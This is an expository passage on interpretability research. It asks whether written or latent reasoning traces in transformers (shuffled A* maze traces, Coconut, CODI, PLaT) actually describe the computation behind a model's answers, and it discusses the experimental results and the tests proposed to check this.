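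Filler looks meaningless, but text can also look like a plan and have no connection to the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find a route through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Before the route, the models wrote a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* repeatedly explores the cell $n$ with the lowest

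$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance from the start and $h(n)$ an estimate of the distance to the goal. The trace lists every cell the search considers, with both numbers. Unlike ordinary written reasoning, it has an exact meaning that a program can check. The researchers counted a trace as valid only if every step was legal in the given maze and the search led to the route in the answer.

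One model was trained on correct traces, a second on the same mazes and routes but with each maze given the trace from a different one, and a third on routes alone. On mazes of the kind used in training, the model without traces found a correct route 10.0% of the time, the one with correct traces 79.9%, and the one with shuffled traces 83.3%. The model trained on shuffled traces produced no valid traces. Models trained and tested on another kind of maze, with loops and open spaces, scored 56.2% with correct traces and 89.1% with shuffled ones.

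A reader who took the shuffled model's trace as its plan would expect a route through a different maze. A large gain in accuracy from writing a trace is therefore not evidence that the model follows what the trace describes. If the shuffled model plans its route, it does so in its activations.

It isn't clear why irrelevant traces help. They may act as filler, giving the model more positions at which to work on the real maze. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent format matters more than correct content, since models trained on a mixture of correct and shuffled traces did worse than those trained on either kind alone. The traces might also teach the model general facts about moving through mazes. Training another model with each trace replaced by an equal number of dots would help separate these explanations.

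Correct traces may still be useful as plans, despite the experiment's results. When the model trained on correct traces solved the first kind of maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, so a reader could nearly always have predicted the route from it. But the trace and route can match without the model following the trace. An editing test could check this by giving both models a trace from another maze just before they write the route. A model that follows its trace should go wrong, while the shuffled model should do about as well as before.

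Further training can also weaken the match between valid traces and correct answers. Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes on the mazes with loops. The accuracy of the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

### Vectors in place of words

A more radical change is to leave out the tokens. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Instead of choosing a token, the model uses its last hidden state as its next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the general scheme as

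$$h_t=F_\theta\big(E(x),e_1,\dots,e_t\big),\qquad e_{t+1}=g(h_t)$$

where $E(x)$ is the question as the network reads it, $h_t$ is the last hidden state after $t$ extra steps, and $e_{t+1}$ is the next input. In Coconut, $g$ leaves the vector unchanged. In CODI, a later design, it is a small trained network.

Unlike filler tokens, each of these steps feeds its result back into the bottom layer, so six steps give the model a much longer serial computation than six dots would.

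The model first trains on ordinary written reasoning. The researchers then replace the written steps in stages, starting with the first, using one or two vectors per step. They tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with school arithmetic problems (GSM8k) and with ProsQA, the graph of made-up facts. Each ProsQA question offers two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time.

| Before the answer | GSM8k | ProsQA |
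|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Nothing | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Pause tokens, same staged training | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Nothing, same staged training | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Hao and colleagues argue that one vector can represent several possible next steps, which would let the model search many routes at once. To show this, they made the model switch from vectors to words partway through a ProsQA problem. After one vector, the most likely next category was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", on a different branch, with a probability of 0.87. The model therefore hadn't committed to its first preference. If these alternatives guided its later choices, they would be close to an internal plan.

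The last two rows of the table give reason to doubt that the search solves the problem. Nearly all the improvement on ProsQA remains when the model gets the same staged training without continuous thoughts. On GSM8k, the continuous thoughts do seem to matter.

### Stopping the vectors early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested more directly whether models need these vectors. They retrained Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, or used an existing version, and made the models answer after zero to all six latent steps. On ProsQA and a similar logic task, the models usually gave their final answer without any latent steps. On GSM8k, they typically needed half to two-thirds of the steps.

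As with deleting a chain of thought, this shows that the model can do without the vectors, but it may still use them when they are present. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept that Coconut may search when it runs normally. But the search can't be necessary for its high score, and they suggest that the score may come from the training.

They then looked for the expected calculations in the vectors on GSM8k. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. With the logit lens, the top token was 30 at one latent step, 40 three steps later, and 70 after that. When numbers from the question also counted as found, the researchers recovered a complete correct solution for 93% of Coconut's correct answers and 71% of CODI's. They found solutions taken from other problems at most 7% of the time, even with five tries, so the method does not recover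 just any solution they search for.

So someone who has the activations and knows the solution can partly read the vectors. To show that the model uses the 40, researchers would have to intervene, for example by replacing the vector that holds it with one from a problem where the sudokus took 50 minutes and checking whether the answer changes from 70 to 80. Even then, the 40 would be an intermediate result, not a plan. A plan would have to include something like the decision to add the two times at the end, represented early enough to guide the steps before that addition.

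### A planner that never reads its own text

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, go further and describe latent reasoning as planning. Their system, PLaT, has two networks. The Planner produces a sequence of vectors from the question, and the Decoder turns each vector into up to eight tokens of text. The Planner receives its own earlier vectors but never the text:

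$$s_k=\phi\big(\mathcal{M}(x,s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})\big),\qquad y_k\sim P_{\mathcal{D}}(\,\cdot\mid s_k)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the Planner, $\phi$ is a small network that converts the Planner's last hidden state into the vector $s_k$, and $y_k$ is the text that the Decoder $\mathcal{D}$ produces from $s_k$.

The output can look like a normal chain of thought, but editing one segment can't affect the next because the model doesn't carry the edit forward. If a researcher changes a number in the text and the answer stays the same, they can correctly conclude that the model doesn't follow its text, but the design guarantees this result. To influence later steps, the researcher has to change the vectors.

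The text also doesn't reliably show what the vectors encode. The Planner produces the same vectors each time for a given question, so any differences between sampled answers come from the Decoder. On GSM8k, with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, PLaT's first sampled answer was correct 36.2% of the time, but at least one of 128 samples was correct for 80.6% of questions. The same vectors must often lead to both right and wrong answers, and a single sampled text doesn't show which of the two, if either, they make more likely. CODI did better on the first sample (54.6%) but reached only 72.4% with 128. A model that wrote ordinary reasoning beat PLaT on both measures.

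Wang and colleagues use "planning" more loosely than the definition that requires a later goal. Training optimises each vector to produce the next piece of a solution, so each vector is a step in that solution. An early vector would hold a plan if it also represented a later goal, such as the final answer, and changing that representation changed the intermediate steps to lead to the new goal.

### Extra steps and readable words

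A chain of thought usually gives the model more token positions, returns results to the first layer, and describes the reasoning in words. In these cases, some of those properties occur without the others.

| Before the answer | More positions | Results return to the first layer | Words that describe the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | yes | no | no |
| Search trace for another maze | yes | possibly | no, though the words are readable |
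| Continuous thoughts | yes | yes | no |
| PLaT | yes | yes | uncertain, and the Planner never reads them |
| Chain of thought that the model follows | yes | yes | yes |

A model can therefore take extra steps without describing them in readable words. Better answers after more tokens are evidence that the extra steps help, but they don't show that the words describe those steps. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry a computation from one pass to the next, from reasoning text, which is what a person understands when reading the same tokens.

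Developers can also separate the two properties on purpose. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) proposes a chain of thought made of special tokens that aren't human language, so that a few of them can store information for the answer. Researchers could still delete or swap these tokens as easily as words, and could learn that the answer depends on a particular token without being able to read what it means.
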